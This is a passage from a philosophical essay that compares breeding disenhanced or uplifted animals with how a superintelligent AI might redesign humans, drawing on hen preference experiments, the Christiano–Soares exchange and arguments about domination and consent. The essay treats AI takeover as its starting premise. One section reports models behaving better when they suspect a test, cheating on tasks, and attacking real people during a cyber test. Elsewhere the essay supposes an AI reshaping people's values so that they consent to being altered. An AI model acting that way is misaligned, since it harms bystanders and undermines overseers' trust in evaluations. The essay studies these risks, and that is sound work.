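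The argument is convincing when applied to an AI that no longer needs people as they are, but it is weaker before that point. An AI that still depended on humans to run power stations and chip factories would have a reason not to tamper with them, much as a farmer with one good sheepdog has a reason not to experiment on it. That protection would last only as long as the dependence, which the AI might work to end.

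Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI which specifically cared about human welfare would be a different case. They point out that pressure on factory farms to treat chickens better comes from people who care about chickens at least a little, and that wanting only eggs would never produce it. This suggests that an AI which gave human welfare a little weight would resemble the ordinary shopper more than the producer or the reformer. The shopper would rather chickens did not suffer but mostly wants cheap food.

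Shoppers' mild concern for farm animals has brought promises of better housing, but fast-growing broilers remain standard, and there is still no market for animals engineered to be content in bad conditions. This record suggests that mild concern leads to neglect with some modest reforms, and gives little support to the prediction that it leads to redesign. But people have had poor tools for altering how animals feel, and many find the idea repellent, while an AI might have excellent tools and no such aversion.

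### Changing animals for their own good

Unlike disenhanced livestock, redesigned wild animals would not be used to make products. In a 2010 essay for the New York Times, the philosopher Jeff McMahan asked whether people should end predation if they could do so with little sacrifice, either by letting carnivorous species die out or by altering them genetically so that their descendants ate plants. He was inclined to think that people have a reason to want this, but he accepted that interfering with poorly understood ecosystems could do great harm.

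McMahan's proposal is benevolent, but it would alter the lion mainly for the gazelle's benefit, much as people would edit malarial mosquitoes to protect children. An AI could redesign humans for similar reasons, without wanting anything from them or thinking it would make them happier. For instance, it might remove people's aggression to protect their neighbours, or their appetite for meat to protect chickens.

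Benevolence is purest when the modification is meant to benefit the altered animal itself. Some transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome biological limits, think people have a duty to "uplift" animals by enhancing their minds and giving them a more human-like life. *How to Become a Post-Dog* objects that uplift ultimately aims at "the destruction of the animal as an animal". On this view, uplift denies animals the freedom to live as the kind of creature they are, and it reaffirms a myth of human superiority by making them less alien and more acceptable to humans.

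Uplift adds capacities where disenhancement removes them, so the objection to uplift can't rest on the animal's having lost an ability. One part of the objection is that the uplifter's motive is to make animals more like people. A transhumanist could answer that fairly easily, since transhumanists want to enhance humans as well and so hardly treat existing humans as the ideal. The other part, which is harder to answer, is that even an uplifter who loves dogs makes a creature that is good by the uplifter's standard and gives no weight to the dog's own way of living.

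The AI's own standard would do the same to people. Benevolence removes one reason for redesigning them, the wish to get more out of them or spend less on them, but can supply another. In the earlier invented numbers, *w* was the value the AI places on a point of someone's welfare and *p* the loss it counts for editing that person. Take an AI that has no use for the resources that editing would free. If edited and unedited people can both reach a score of 10 and no more, editing gains nothing, and even a slight reluctance prevents it. Now suppose that edited people can reach 12 by the AI's own standard. Editing gains two points per person, so the AI edits whenever

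*p* < 2*w*.

The more the AI cares about people's welfare, as it measures welfare, the larger *w* becomes and the more readily it edits them. Greater concern protects people only if it also raises *p*, as it would if the AI's concern included leaving people as they are. So the analogy still works as a forecast when the AI is a sincere benefactor. Such an AI may redesign people more ambitiously than one that only wants to save on heating.

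Nobody has yet redesigned a wild predator for the sake of its prey, or uplifted a dog, so these proposals are evidence only of what well-meaning people can persuade themselves to want. The people who make them are also a small and unusual minority.

### Do the objections from motive survive a sincere benefactor?

Thompson answered his own puzzle by arguing that disenhancing livestock displays arrogance, coldness and venality. A sincere benefactor gains nothing and acts out of concern, so it is neither venal nor cold, but it could still be arrogant. Someone who rebuilds another creature to match their own idea of a good life puts enormous trust in that idea, and people who know they mean well may be slower to question it.

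Even the charge of arrogance is shaky when the modifier is an AI. Arrogance usually involves overrating oneself, and a superintelligent AI that claimed to understand human happiness better than humans do might be right. If so, whatever was wrong with its conduct would be something other than arrogance.

Racine describes another of Thompson's comparisons, between a small factory owner trying to survive under pressure from competitors and the market leaders who set the terms of competition. The workers suffer the same harm in both cases, but the market leaders seem to have the worse character. As with the single farmer and the whole society, the two differ mainly in how much they could change, and only indirectly in what they want. A kind market leader who left the factories as they were would still be to blame.

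In *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context*, Murphy and Kabasenche look beyond the individual modifier to a "logic of domination", which the ecofeminist philosopher Karen Warren describes as common to the oppression of women and of animals. People who follow this logic rank beings by value, think in opposed pairs such as mind and body, and assume that superiority justifies subordinating whatever ranks lower. Murphy and Kabasenche see this logic in disenhancement because people who truly valued an animal's capacities would try to give it better experiences before removing its ability to have them.

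They don't think kindness is enough to escape it. They draw a parallel with benevolent sexism, where a man who always pays the bill may be generous each time, but the habit helps keep women financially dependent. Edits that spare cattle pain could help sustain factory farming in the same way, as Devolder also warned. *Making sense of animal disenhancement* also rejects disenhancement because of the social institutions in which it would operate, though it grants that the arguments in favor are strong.

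These objections are persuasive about farming, where the institutions exist and have a long record. They apply less directly to a benefactor outside any such system. If an AI had no farm to keep running and did not regard people as inferior, anyone who called its edits domination would have to show that they supported some other kind of oppression, not just that they resembled what farmers do.

Murphy and Kabasenche also offer a test of motive that works well for the AI with only slight concern for people. They describe someone who wants to improve animals' experience, but only if doing so doesn't reduce production or efficiency. This motive is not purely altruistic, but they concede that few motives are. So they ask whether the concern is consistent, judging by whether the person has taken other opportunities to make animals' lives better. Industrial farming does badly on this test. Shriver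 and McConnachie do rather well, since they would prefer a shift away from livestock. A sincere benefactor would pass, but an AI would fail if it edited people to be content with little and passed up easy ways of giving them more.

The philosopher Clare Palmer finds it hard to see why people who disenhance animals must have a flawed character. Murphy and Kabasenche reply that a caring person wants a meaningful relationship with the creatures in their care, and so would not remove the capacities that make one possible. This reply works for a farmer who is fond of the herd, but it is less clear that a benefactor must want a relationship with those it helps. Few people think less of a gift of money because the giver will never meet the recipient.

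One argument against disenhancement is stronger when the benefactor is more sincere. It holds that if the animals' suffering is the whole problem, there is no reason to stop at modest edits, and the logical end is an animal with no experiences at all. A half-hearted modifier might stop early because it had other priorities, but a devoted one that cared only about preventing distress would remove all experience. The argument does not apply to a benefactor that also values pleasure, friendship or knowledge, so it is an objection to a narrow standard of welfare, and the motive only determines how thoroughly the modifier applies that standard.

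### The kind master

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, raises an objection that does not depend on motive. In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it and, with luck, "they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that making such an AI friendly, as many researchers seek to do, would not solve the problem, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets".

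Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which holds that people lose their freedom through *domination*. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it uses that power kindly or never uses it. Interference is arbitrary when the interfering party isn't forced to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A democratic government can therefore tax its citizens without dominating them, provided they can contest its decisions and ultimately remove it from power.

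Sparrow argues that even a friendly AI that interfered only for people's own good would be a dictator. People could not resist a superintelligent AI if it changed its mind, so their liberty would last only as long as its goodwill. Even if the AI were guaranteed never to want to harm anyone, he thinks people would remain unfree as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. Only a design that made it impossible for the AI to want to harm people would help, and he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent might also lock in a mistaken idea of people's interests.

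The argument also applies to livestock, at least if animals can be dominated. Jones's lecture suggests a milder arrangement, like that of a cat that can ignore its owner and go out through the flap for the night. For Jones, this ability to leave or refuse separates coexistence from being kept. Sparrow would presumably think it also matters who can lock the flap.

Sparrow objects to the AI's power even before it alters anyone. An AI that edited every human being would therefore dominate them no more than one that left them all alone, and the objection can't explain what is specially bad about being redesigned. But redesign can hide domination from the people who suffer it. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow uses it to argue that humans would end up pandering to a superior AI as dogs do to their owners. If the AI had edited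 out their fear, however, they could look it in the eye calmly, without pandering, and pass the test while remaining entirely in its power.

Some philosophers define domination partly by motive. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines it as using power to shape another's conduct for one's own goals, without regard for the other's conception of a good life. It defines assistance, the opposite, as supporting people's choices because those choices matter to their own conception of a good life. By these definitions, the broiler producer dominates, while a benefactor who served people's own values would not. A benefactor that promoted welfare by its own standard fits neither definition neatly. It exploits nobody, but it still advances its own goal, so it would be odd to call this assistance.

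Luck (2024) gives the most direct reply to Sparrow in *Freedom, AI and God*, whose subtitle suggests that being dominated by a friendly super-AI "might not be so bad". In *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) summarise Luck as proposing that a benevolent AI might "rightly" dominate people by allowing them only as much freedom as they need, somewhat as believers think God does. They consider the proposal highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and worse if people don't.

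Luck's comparison with God seems unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already trust the AI, because believers are certain of God's goodness, while the AI's goodness is in doubt. But a simpler argument also supports Luck's side. Domination is one bad thing among others, and someone dying of a disease that only a dominating AI could cure might reasonably accept being dominated. Sparrow himself allows that people might be right to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, but he denies that the AI's kindness would make them free.

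It is also unclear what would make people free. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that republicans normally recommend reforming institutions, which works because legislators are capable enough to, for example, monitor a central bank and change its mandate. If the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, there is no institution to fix, and a formal right to overrule the AI is of little use to people who can't exercise it. Giving humans power over the AI raises another problem, because a veto that anyone could exercise at any time, for any reason, is a textbook case of arbitrary power, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes. If AIs were the sort of beings that should be free from domination, Sparrow's premise would count against human control of them too.

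### What current models' conduct can show

If motive affects the forecast, it would help to know what motives AI systems have. The best available evidence comes from testing current models, but good behaviour in a test is becoming harder to interpret. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well while wondering whether it is being observed may be well-meaning, or may be doing what it thinks the examiners want.

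A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought. Anthropic's audits looked for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the audits found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

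In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a sister model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, with and without an added line telling it that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. It made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used only one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, a fall that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that the newer model avoids cheating simply because it dislikes cheating.

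XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5, an earlier model. The two explanations are better training and awareness of being evaluated, and both could be partly true.

Bad behaviour is more informative. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. People, too, often do harm without feeling malicious because they conveniently believe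 that nobody will get hurt. The researchers recommend treating such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the victims are simulated.

Even perfect conduct in these tests would not show why an AI behaves well, which is the question that matters most for the comparison with livestock. A farmer who wants only eggs will treat a sick hen, since sick hens lay badly, and will look just like a farmer who loves hens until getting eggs and caring for hens require different actions. Similarly, an AI that valued people's welfare by its own standard and one that valued it by theirs would both answer medical questions carefully and decline to help a poisoner. They would behave differently once altering people became easier than helping them, and no current model has that choice.

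## Does it matter that humans can say what they value?

An AI could judge people's welfare by their own standard more easily than a farmer could judge hens' welfare by theirs, because people can say what they want and complain when they get something else.

The difference between humans, who can say what they value, and livestock, which can't, is smaller than it seems. Researchers have used doors and cages to test what hens want since the 1970s, yet well over a hundred million European hens still live in cages. Knowing what a creature wants protects it only if whoever has power over it wants to act on that knowledge. Speech still makes one important difference, because people can say what they think of a plan to change them, and no experiment can find out what a hen thinks of such a plan.

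### Would a slightly kind AI take no for an answer?

Christiano gives the most hopeful account of what speech could do. In an online exchange with Soares, he argued that people care a little about real cows getting what they want, in addition to having tastes about cows that a specially designed cow-shaped object might satisfy better. People kill cows when it helps them achieve other goals, but Christiano doesn't think they would do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He guesses that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of whatever weak creatures happened to exist, although cows would get only a small part of that.

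Christiano finds it odd to be confident that AIs will lack this slight concern, because humans have it and are the only minds of this kind that anyone has observed. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and reward them for being kind to people. He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions.

Christiano expects ordinary helpers who learn that someone really dislikes their help to try helping in another way. He imagines humans meeting a weaker alien species that can communicate clearly and whose preferences are about as coherent as human ones. Before the humans arrive, one alien predicts that the humans will leave the species alone with a tiny share of the universe, and another predicts that they will impose a transformation as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the first prediction is more sensible. He allows that some utilitarians might insist on the transformation,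 but he thinks most people would ask the aliens, learn that they hated the idea, and drop it.

If this is right, the comparison with livestock does not predict what any AI that cares about people in this way would do. If such an AI proposed to alter humanity, many people would tell it that they objected, which hens cannot tell a breeder.

Soares replied by asking what "getting what they want" means. He uses *pseudokindness* to mean caring about satisfying, in some sense, the preferences of existing weak agents, and he thinks most of those senses would not suit humans. A person's *stated* preferences are what they say they want, and their *revealed* preferences are what their choices suggest they want. Someone who swears every morning to give up smoking and buys cigarettes every afternoon has stated one preference and revealed another. A person's *extrapolated* preferences are what they would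 want if they were better informed and had reflected for longer, so a helper working these out must decide which facts to supply and how much reflection is enough.

An AI could sincerely care about any of these. Soares accepts that it could work out which one people would choose on reflection, but he doubts that it would care about that one in particular. For example, an AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up, and the baby has no opinion about that.

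Soares also doubts that humans themselves are pseudokind. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but he would rather spend it on satisfying them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship. He expects people who met a young alien species to do something similar. If he is right, even kind people usually have ideas about what those they help should become, and an AI's ideas would be stranger.

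In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares list ways an AI could misread "free people getting what they want", which they offer as examples rather than predictions. The AI might grant every wish within a small limit on energy and matter, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might separate people so that they couldn't kill one another, then let all but the most careful ruin their minds with foolish wishes. It might build a small world that satisfied people's spite as fully as their love. It might count nearly all living things as people and make a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might copy everyone's brain into a simulation and not intervene, so that the first to master the environment ruled it until the stars died.

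Christiano's helper, who backs off when people object, would avoid some of these outcomes. People about to become digital subjects of a dictator would presumably protest, and so would people who had lost their planet to nematodes. The wishes are a different problem, because there the AI does exactly what people tell it to do, and they find out afterwards that they should have asked for something else.

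Christiano answered that avoiding catastrophe doesn't require anyone to extrapolate preferences perfectly. People who try to respect others' preferences usually rely on cruder ideas, such as autonomy and self-determination, and on what the others want at the time. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that a helper who fears getting an alien's preferences wrong can leave the alien alone.

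The best reply to Soares seems to be that a helper can leave people alone without settling many philosophical questions. But this works only if the helper also leaves them enough to live on, which a rule against editing people would not guarantee.

Soares didn't concede the main point, partly because he thinks people might agree to each step on the way to a bad outcome. But the exchange made him somewhat more inclined to expect that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it liked, rather than kill them as he had previously expected. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that slight kindness will refute the forecast. Someone who accepts Christiano's argument that AIs may care about people, but not his argument that they would respect a refusal, should think redesign more likely than before.

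### Asking a hen

Christiano's evidence about slight kindness comes from how humans treat weaker creatures, so it is fair to look at what people did when they learned what hens want. Experiments have largely answered the obvious objection that hens can't tell anyone what they want.

Dawkins (1977), in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, gave hens continuous access to both a commercial battery cage and a large pen, and found no preference. Given a choice between a battery cage and an outside run, the hens clearly preferred the run, although their previous experience strongly influenced what they chose. Egg producers and campaigners could each have quoted the result that suited them.

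A choice between two things shows which one a hen prefers but not how strongly, so later experiments made hens give something up. Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, found that hens would enter cages so small that they could hardly turn round if doing so gave them access to litter, the loose material hens scratch and bathe in. According to *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment*, her hens normally chose a littered cage without food over a wire-floored cage with food, but did the opposite if they had not been fed beforehand.

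In *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types* (Lagadic and Faure, 1987), hens gave litter a low priority compared with a larger cage. The two studies differ on which matters more, but in both, hens preferred more space to less and litter to bare wire.

Other researchers have made hens work to move between pens. In *The Value of Environmental Resources to Domestic Hens* (2003), twelve hens learned to push a locked door that opened once they had pushed hard enough for long enough. The door separated a home pen, which had food, water, litter and a perch, from a pen with an enclosed nest box. Each day a hen got a chance to push her way to the nest 80, 60, 40 or 20 minutes before she was due to lay. After one to four hours in the nest pen, she got a chance to push her way home.

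The hens pushed harder for the nest as laying approached, and harder for the home pen the longer they had been away from it. Forty minutes before laying, they worked about as hard for the nest as they did for the home pen after four hours without food, and twenty minutes before laying they worked harder still. A hen about to lay apparently wants a nest more than she wants food after four hours without it.

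Cartoni Mancinelli, Chiattelli and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test using weights in *Assessing the motivation of laying hens to outdoor space access*. Nine hens had to push through a transparent door, first to reach feed and then, in a test some days later, to reach a grassy outdoor area. The door started at 150 g and became 100 g heavier every two days. No hen reached the feed once the door weighed 650 g, but some still got outside when it weighed up to 750 g, nearly half the average hen's weight.

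On average, the heaviest door a hen would push was about 445 g for both food and the outdoors. But demand for the outdoors fell less steeply as the door got heavier, and the hens put in more effort per day to get there. There were only nine birds, all in one pen, and they took the outdoor test second, after two weeks' practice with heavy doors. They also got 90 g of feed each evening whether or not they had pushed, so they were never very hungry. Hens clearly care a good deal about grass, but it would be rash to conclude that they care about it more than food.

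Hens' choices seem to reflect real preferences rather than just what a hen happens to do that day. *The Gordon Memorial Lecture* (Nicol, 2023) describes an experiment that gave hens repeated choices between three environments, two at a time. Individual hens tended to pick the same one at least five times out of six. Their choices were also transitive more often than chance would explain, meaning that a hen that preferred A to B and B to C would usually prefer A to C.

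Experiments can also suggest why a hen prefers one thing to another. Perches offer both height and something to grip, so one experiment gave hens a choice between a high grid and a low perch. They chose the grid, which suggests that height matters more to them. Another experiment tested producers' claim that caged birds probably get used to the lack of space. Hens released after one or two months in close confinement stretched and flapped far more than usual, so the wish to move seems to build up while they can't act on it.

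Nicol concludes that "only a hen can tell us what really matters" and treats the hen's preference as a gold standard for assessing welfare. The standard is imperfect, because some hens persistently prefer a different place to live from the majority, as Paul, Browne and colleagues note in *Assessing animal welfare*. Paul and colleagues also compared hens' preferences with other signs of welfare, such as stress measures and whether a hen responds to an ambiguous signal as if it promised a reward. Several of the measures agreed, but together they didn't give a single answer, much as the measures of blind hens' welfare conflicted.

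### What people did with the answers

This research influenced the law. The European Union banned conventional battery cages from January 2012, 35 years after Dawkins published her first results. But the ban allowed enriched cages, which hold larger groups and include perches, scratch mats and nest boxes. Each bird gets 750 square centimetres, about a fifth more than a sheet of A4 paper.

A keeper can use preference tests to find out which improvements matter to a hen, then choose the ones that fit in a cage, such as a nest box rather than a field. An AI whose objective gives little weight to human welfare might use human testimony in a similar way, asking people what they want in order to find the wishes that take the fewest resources to satisfy.

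FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports that about 135 million hens, 34.5% of the EU flock, were in enriched cages in 2025. Under leaked plans, existing producers would have twelve years to convert, so some cages might remain until 2040. The European Commission provisionally estimates that the reforms would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg, including 0.1 cent for ending the killing of male chicks.

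The remaining 0.2 cents per egg comes to 60 cents a year for a hen that lays 300 eggs. If the Commission averaged the cost over all eggs, including those from hens already cage-free, the cost per caged hen would be about €1.75 a year. Either way, people have known for decades that hens want more than a cage provides, and have hesitated to pay this much to provide it.

Producers have better arguments for cages than money. The American Veterinary Medical Association lists advantages of conventional cages, including less contact with manure and its parasites, protection from predators and less spread of injurious pecking. Nicol cites an older survey in which about 36% of hens in enriched cages had broken breastbones, compared with more than 80% in multi-tier barns. Those barns and the survival of hens in them have improved a lot since then. A hen that pushes at a door to get outside can't consider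 her future risk of fractures, so a farmer who overrules her isn't always ignoring her interests.

Even so, ignorance was not the main obstacle, or the experiments would have removed it. An AI could learn much more from human speech than a farmer learns from a weighted door, but a person's objection makes a difference only if it raises *p*, the loss the AI counts for editing that person.

Some of the record supports Christiano. People changed their treatment of hens after learning what hens wanted, though slowly and where it was cheap, and roughly 1.4 million Europeans signed a petition to end caged farming. That looks like a slight concern for what animals want. But the hens needed humans with votes to take up their case. If an AI held all the power, people would also depend on somebody stronger to care what they wanted, even though they could say it.

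A farmer who knew nothing about nests might have wronged hens by accident, but one who knows from the experiments how hard hens work for a nest can't plead ignorance for withholding it. An AI that had read everything people ever wrote about what they value would have even less excuse. Both would be overriding a known preference, so the moral comparison holds up rather well here.

### Asking people whether they would like to be different

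A hen can choose between environments, but she can't choose between being as she is and being blind or unable to feel pain, because she can't try both or understand the choice. She may not even compare her present life with her past one. In Nicol's experiments, hens moved from good housing to bad showed little sign of minding more than hens that had always lived in bad housing, and Nicol tentatively concludes that hens judge conditions in absolute terms.

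People have views about which of their own wants are worth keeping. Someone can say that they would be happier without their ambition but want to keep it anyway. These views are the most important information for judging a redesign, so it would help if they were clear.

What people say they value is only fairly clear. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as though they are doing them. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) tested this in *Nozick's Experience Machine*, and only about 30% of their respondents were willing to plug in. Just over half said they would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and nearly 90% said they would take one that improved their overall functioning.

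In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and to say whether they would leave. When he told them that their real life was in a prison, 87% chose to stay. When he said nothing about their real life, 46% stayed, and when he said they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. If contact with reality were all that mattered to people, nearly everyone in the Monaco version should have chosen to leave. De Brigard suspected that people tend to prefer the life they are used to, as Dawkins's hens did.

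An AI that wanted permission to make people content could find some in these answers if it asked about a pill instead of a tank. The answers are still informative. The most popular offer was the one that helped people function better, which resembles edits that would be worth having even in good conditions, such as resistance to disease. Disenhancement is closer to the pill for pleasant experiences, which divided people almost evenly. Unlike the hens, who got what they picked, the people were also making hypothetical choices.

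### Whose standard is it?

Some people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, have debated a proposal to "wirehead" chickens, or alter or drug them so that they suffer less whatever happens to them. The suggestions included painkillers, smaller brains, breeding chickens to enjoy pain, and cutting off chicks' legs so that they couldn't hurt later. The proposal's author argued that most people who say they want to reduce animal suffering really care about something else, because they imagine being a chicken on a farm and reject any remedy they would hate for themselves, even if it would work on a chicken.

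This is partly right. People do tend to judge animals' lives by picturing themselves in them, and a chicken may not mind what a person would. But several critics replied that it is not a mistake to care about more than suffering. Refusing to amputate a healthy leg to prevent arthritis doesn't show indifference to arthritis.

One critic proposed judging whether a change is good for an animal by asking whether the animal, as it is now, would want the change if it understood it. Another participant objected that a chicken can't understand what it would be to have a smaller brain, so the question has no answer, and anyone who gives one is describing a human in a chicken's position. This is the problem with extrapolated preferences in its clearest form, because each addition to the hen's understanding makes the imagined animal less like a hen.

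Hens' behavior provides some evidence about one of the suggestions. In an experiment Nicol describes, hens with broken breastbones preferred to move to a place where they had previously received an opioid painkiller, while uninjured hens showed no such preference. This supports giving painkillers to injured hens, which squeamish people might resist, but does not support drugging healthy hens into permanent bliss.

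An AI could apply the wireheading argument to people, reasoning that they recoil from being made content with very little only because they imagine it with their present minds, and that the redesigned humans would be perfectly happy. When people object to redesigning chickens, they can be accused of projecting a human standard onto a different kind of creature. The same accusation fails when they object to their own redesign, because they are applying their own standard to their own lives. An AI that replaced their standard with its own would be projecting. People might still be wrong about what would be good for them, but anyone who says so needs some reason besides the fact that they are judging as humans.

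Humans' ability to say what they value helps more in judging whether it would be wrong for an AI to redesign them than in predicting whether an AI would do it. When people object to redesigning a hen, it is unclear whether the objection is the hen's or only theirs. A human can remove that doubt by objecting directly.

### What developers write down

AI developers now publish how they want their models to treat people's wishes. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes a revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave. OpenAI organised the revision around five values, including human agency and, as the foundation, faithfulness to human intent. Within limits set by the company, its models should serve what people value, and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of that. In Soares's terms, OpenAI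 wants its models to take stated preferences as strong evidence of something deeper, but not as the whole of it.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to encourage reliance on itself only where people would endorse it on reflection. Anthropic also warns against technology that holds people's attention at the expense of their long-term interests, which implies that revealed preferences are not a sufficient guide. Considering what people would endorse on reflection is a modest use of extrapolated preferences, and respecting their own decisions limits how far Claude should take it.

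Both companies have ended up close to Christiano's position, in which a helper listens to what people say and leaves them in charge of their lives, without first working out in full what they would want under ideal conditions. An AI that really had these aims would fit the breeder's role poorly, because it would treat an objection to being redesigned as a strong reason to stop.

But writing down an aim does not show a disposition to act on it. The General Court of the European Union's press release *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (2026) gives an example involving hens. In 2021, in response to the petition, the European Commission announced that it would propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023. It missed the date and set no new one, and in November 2026 the court ruled that it had failed in its duty to do so. A model's written aim is weaker evidence than the Commission's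 promise, because the developers write it rather than the model, and training the model towards it may produce something else.

Developers can test part of this now, for example by checking whether a model drops a plan when a user says they dislike it. But in such a test the model loses almost nothing by dropping the plan, and the user can always end the conversation.

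## Would human consent settle the matter?

An AI that dropped every plan people disliked could still carry out the plans they agreed to, and some people might agree to be changed. Many already take drugs to calm their fears or dull their cravings, and few would object to an AI that supplied a better drug on request. The ability to consent is therefore a real moral difference between humans and hens. Consent is less useful for predicting what an AI would do, and it is hard to interpret when the change would alter the values a person uses to decide.

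### What makes consent valid

A surgeon and an attacker may make the same cut, but the surgeon's patient has agreed to it. As *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* explains, competent adults can permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the doctrine of informed consent became dominant in medicine only during the twentieth century, when it replaced an ethos of trusting the doctor to know best.

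Another encyclopedia's entry, also titled *Informed Consent*, lists five elements of consent that bioethicists often use. The person must be told the relevant facts, understand them, act voluntarily, be competent to decide, and agree. Competence here means the ability to make the particular decision, so a person may be competent to choose lunch but not an operation.

Voluntary consent requires more than the absence of threats. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, also excludes consent obtained through undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage. The freezing tenants in the earlier comparison might eagerly ask for the landlord's drug, but their agreement wouldn't excuse the landlord, who left them with no better option.

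An AI could get almost everyone to agree to its edits by truthfully announcing that it would give nothing to people who refused. But refusal is a real option only if people who refuse can still live decently, so an AI that wanted valid consent would have to guarantee them a decent life before asking.

Simmons also notes that an agreement's content can make it non-binding. Most legal systems will not enforce a contract to become a slave, for example. An edit that removed a person's ability to object to anything would be similar, because it would take away her power to change her mind. People can still validly choose some permanent changes, such as sterilisation, which leaves them able to regret the choice and say so.

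### What a hen can agree to

Animals can't give consent in this sense, but they can accept or resist what people do to them. Pepper and Healey argue in *Interspecies Justice* that animals sometimes have a right to self-determination, which raises the question of when people may touch, hold, bathe or confine them. They answer that animals can express their will with real authority through *assent* and *dissent*. For example, a dog assents to brushing by leaning into the brush and dissents from a bath by bracing its legs at the bathroom door.

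This gives animals more say than most farming allows, but it gives them no say in their own redesign. A hen that stands still for an injection assents at most to the handling and the needle. She has no view about what the syringe contains. If people may vaccinate her, it is because the vaccine serves her interests, not because she authorised it.

A person's consent can justify a change that their interests alone would not, and their refusal can rule out a change that would benefit them. A competent adult, for example, may turn down a vaccine. Redesigning humans against their will would override a considered refusal, which is a further wrong that breeding blind hens doesn't involve. If the humans agreed, redesigning them may not be wrong at all.

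Even assent means less when one party controls the other's options. In *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*, Healey and Pepper (2025) examine the power people have over pets. A dog can refuse a bath, for example, but its owner decides what other choices it has.

Disenhancement can also remove the capacity to dissent. Wilbur, an imaginary pig engineered to have no unpleasant feelings, would be docile in a way that looked like assent. But his docility would carry no authority, because the engineers had also removed his ability to object. The same would be true of people whose fear or anger an AI had removed.

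### The price of a yes

Consent affects the forecast only if the AI gives weight to refusal. Suppose it follows a strict rule never to edit anyone who has not agreed. In the earlier invented numbers, an AI that would provide for people whether or not it edited them saved 98 units of resources by editing one person. It still saves those 98 units if the person agrees, so it has a reason to use up to 98 units on persuasion. If a month of friendly conversation takes one unit, the AI will have that conversation with everyone.

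If an AI needed people's consent to redesign them, it would have an incentive to change their values first, by talking to them, so that they would agree to the larger change later. A breeder has no such incentive, because breeders don't need a hen's consent. A consent rule could therefore expose people to a pressure that livestock never face, and it would need to cover how the AI obtained consent.

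### One life, two judges

Some changes are especially hard to consent to because they affect the values a person uses to judge them. Suppose an AI could alter someone so that she no longer cared about her ambitions and was happy with a quiet, cheap life. Her present self and her altered self would rate the two lives as follows:

| | Unaltered life | Altered life |
|---|---|---|
| **Present self's rating** | 8 | 2 |
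| **Altered self's rating** | 3 | 10 |

If only the present self's ratings count, the AI must leave her alone, because she rates her current life 8 and the altered life 2. If each life is rated by the self who would live it, the AI should alter her, because the altered self rates her own life 10. If both selves must approve, the AI must again leave her alone, because the present self would not approve.

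Comparing the 10 with the 8 assumes that the two selves use the same scale. The altered self may simply be easier to please. An AI that used this standard would have a reason to produce people who give high ratings to whatever they get.

Always siding with the present self has drawbacks too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, transform what people value. An AI that held people to their present values might keep them from such experiences. In the paper's model, tying an AI more tightly to people's past preferences made the population worse off, although quickly updating the AI's picture of them could offset some of the harm.

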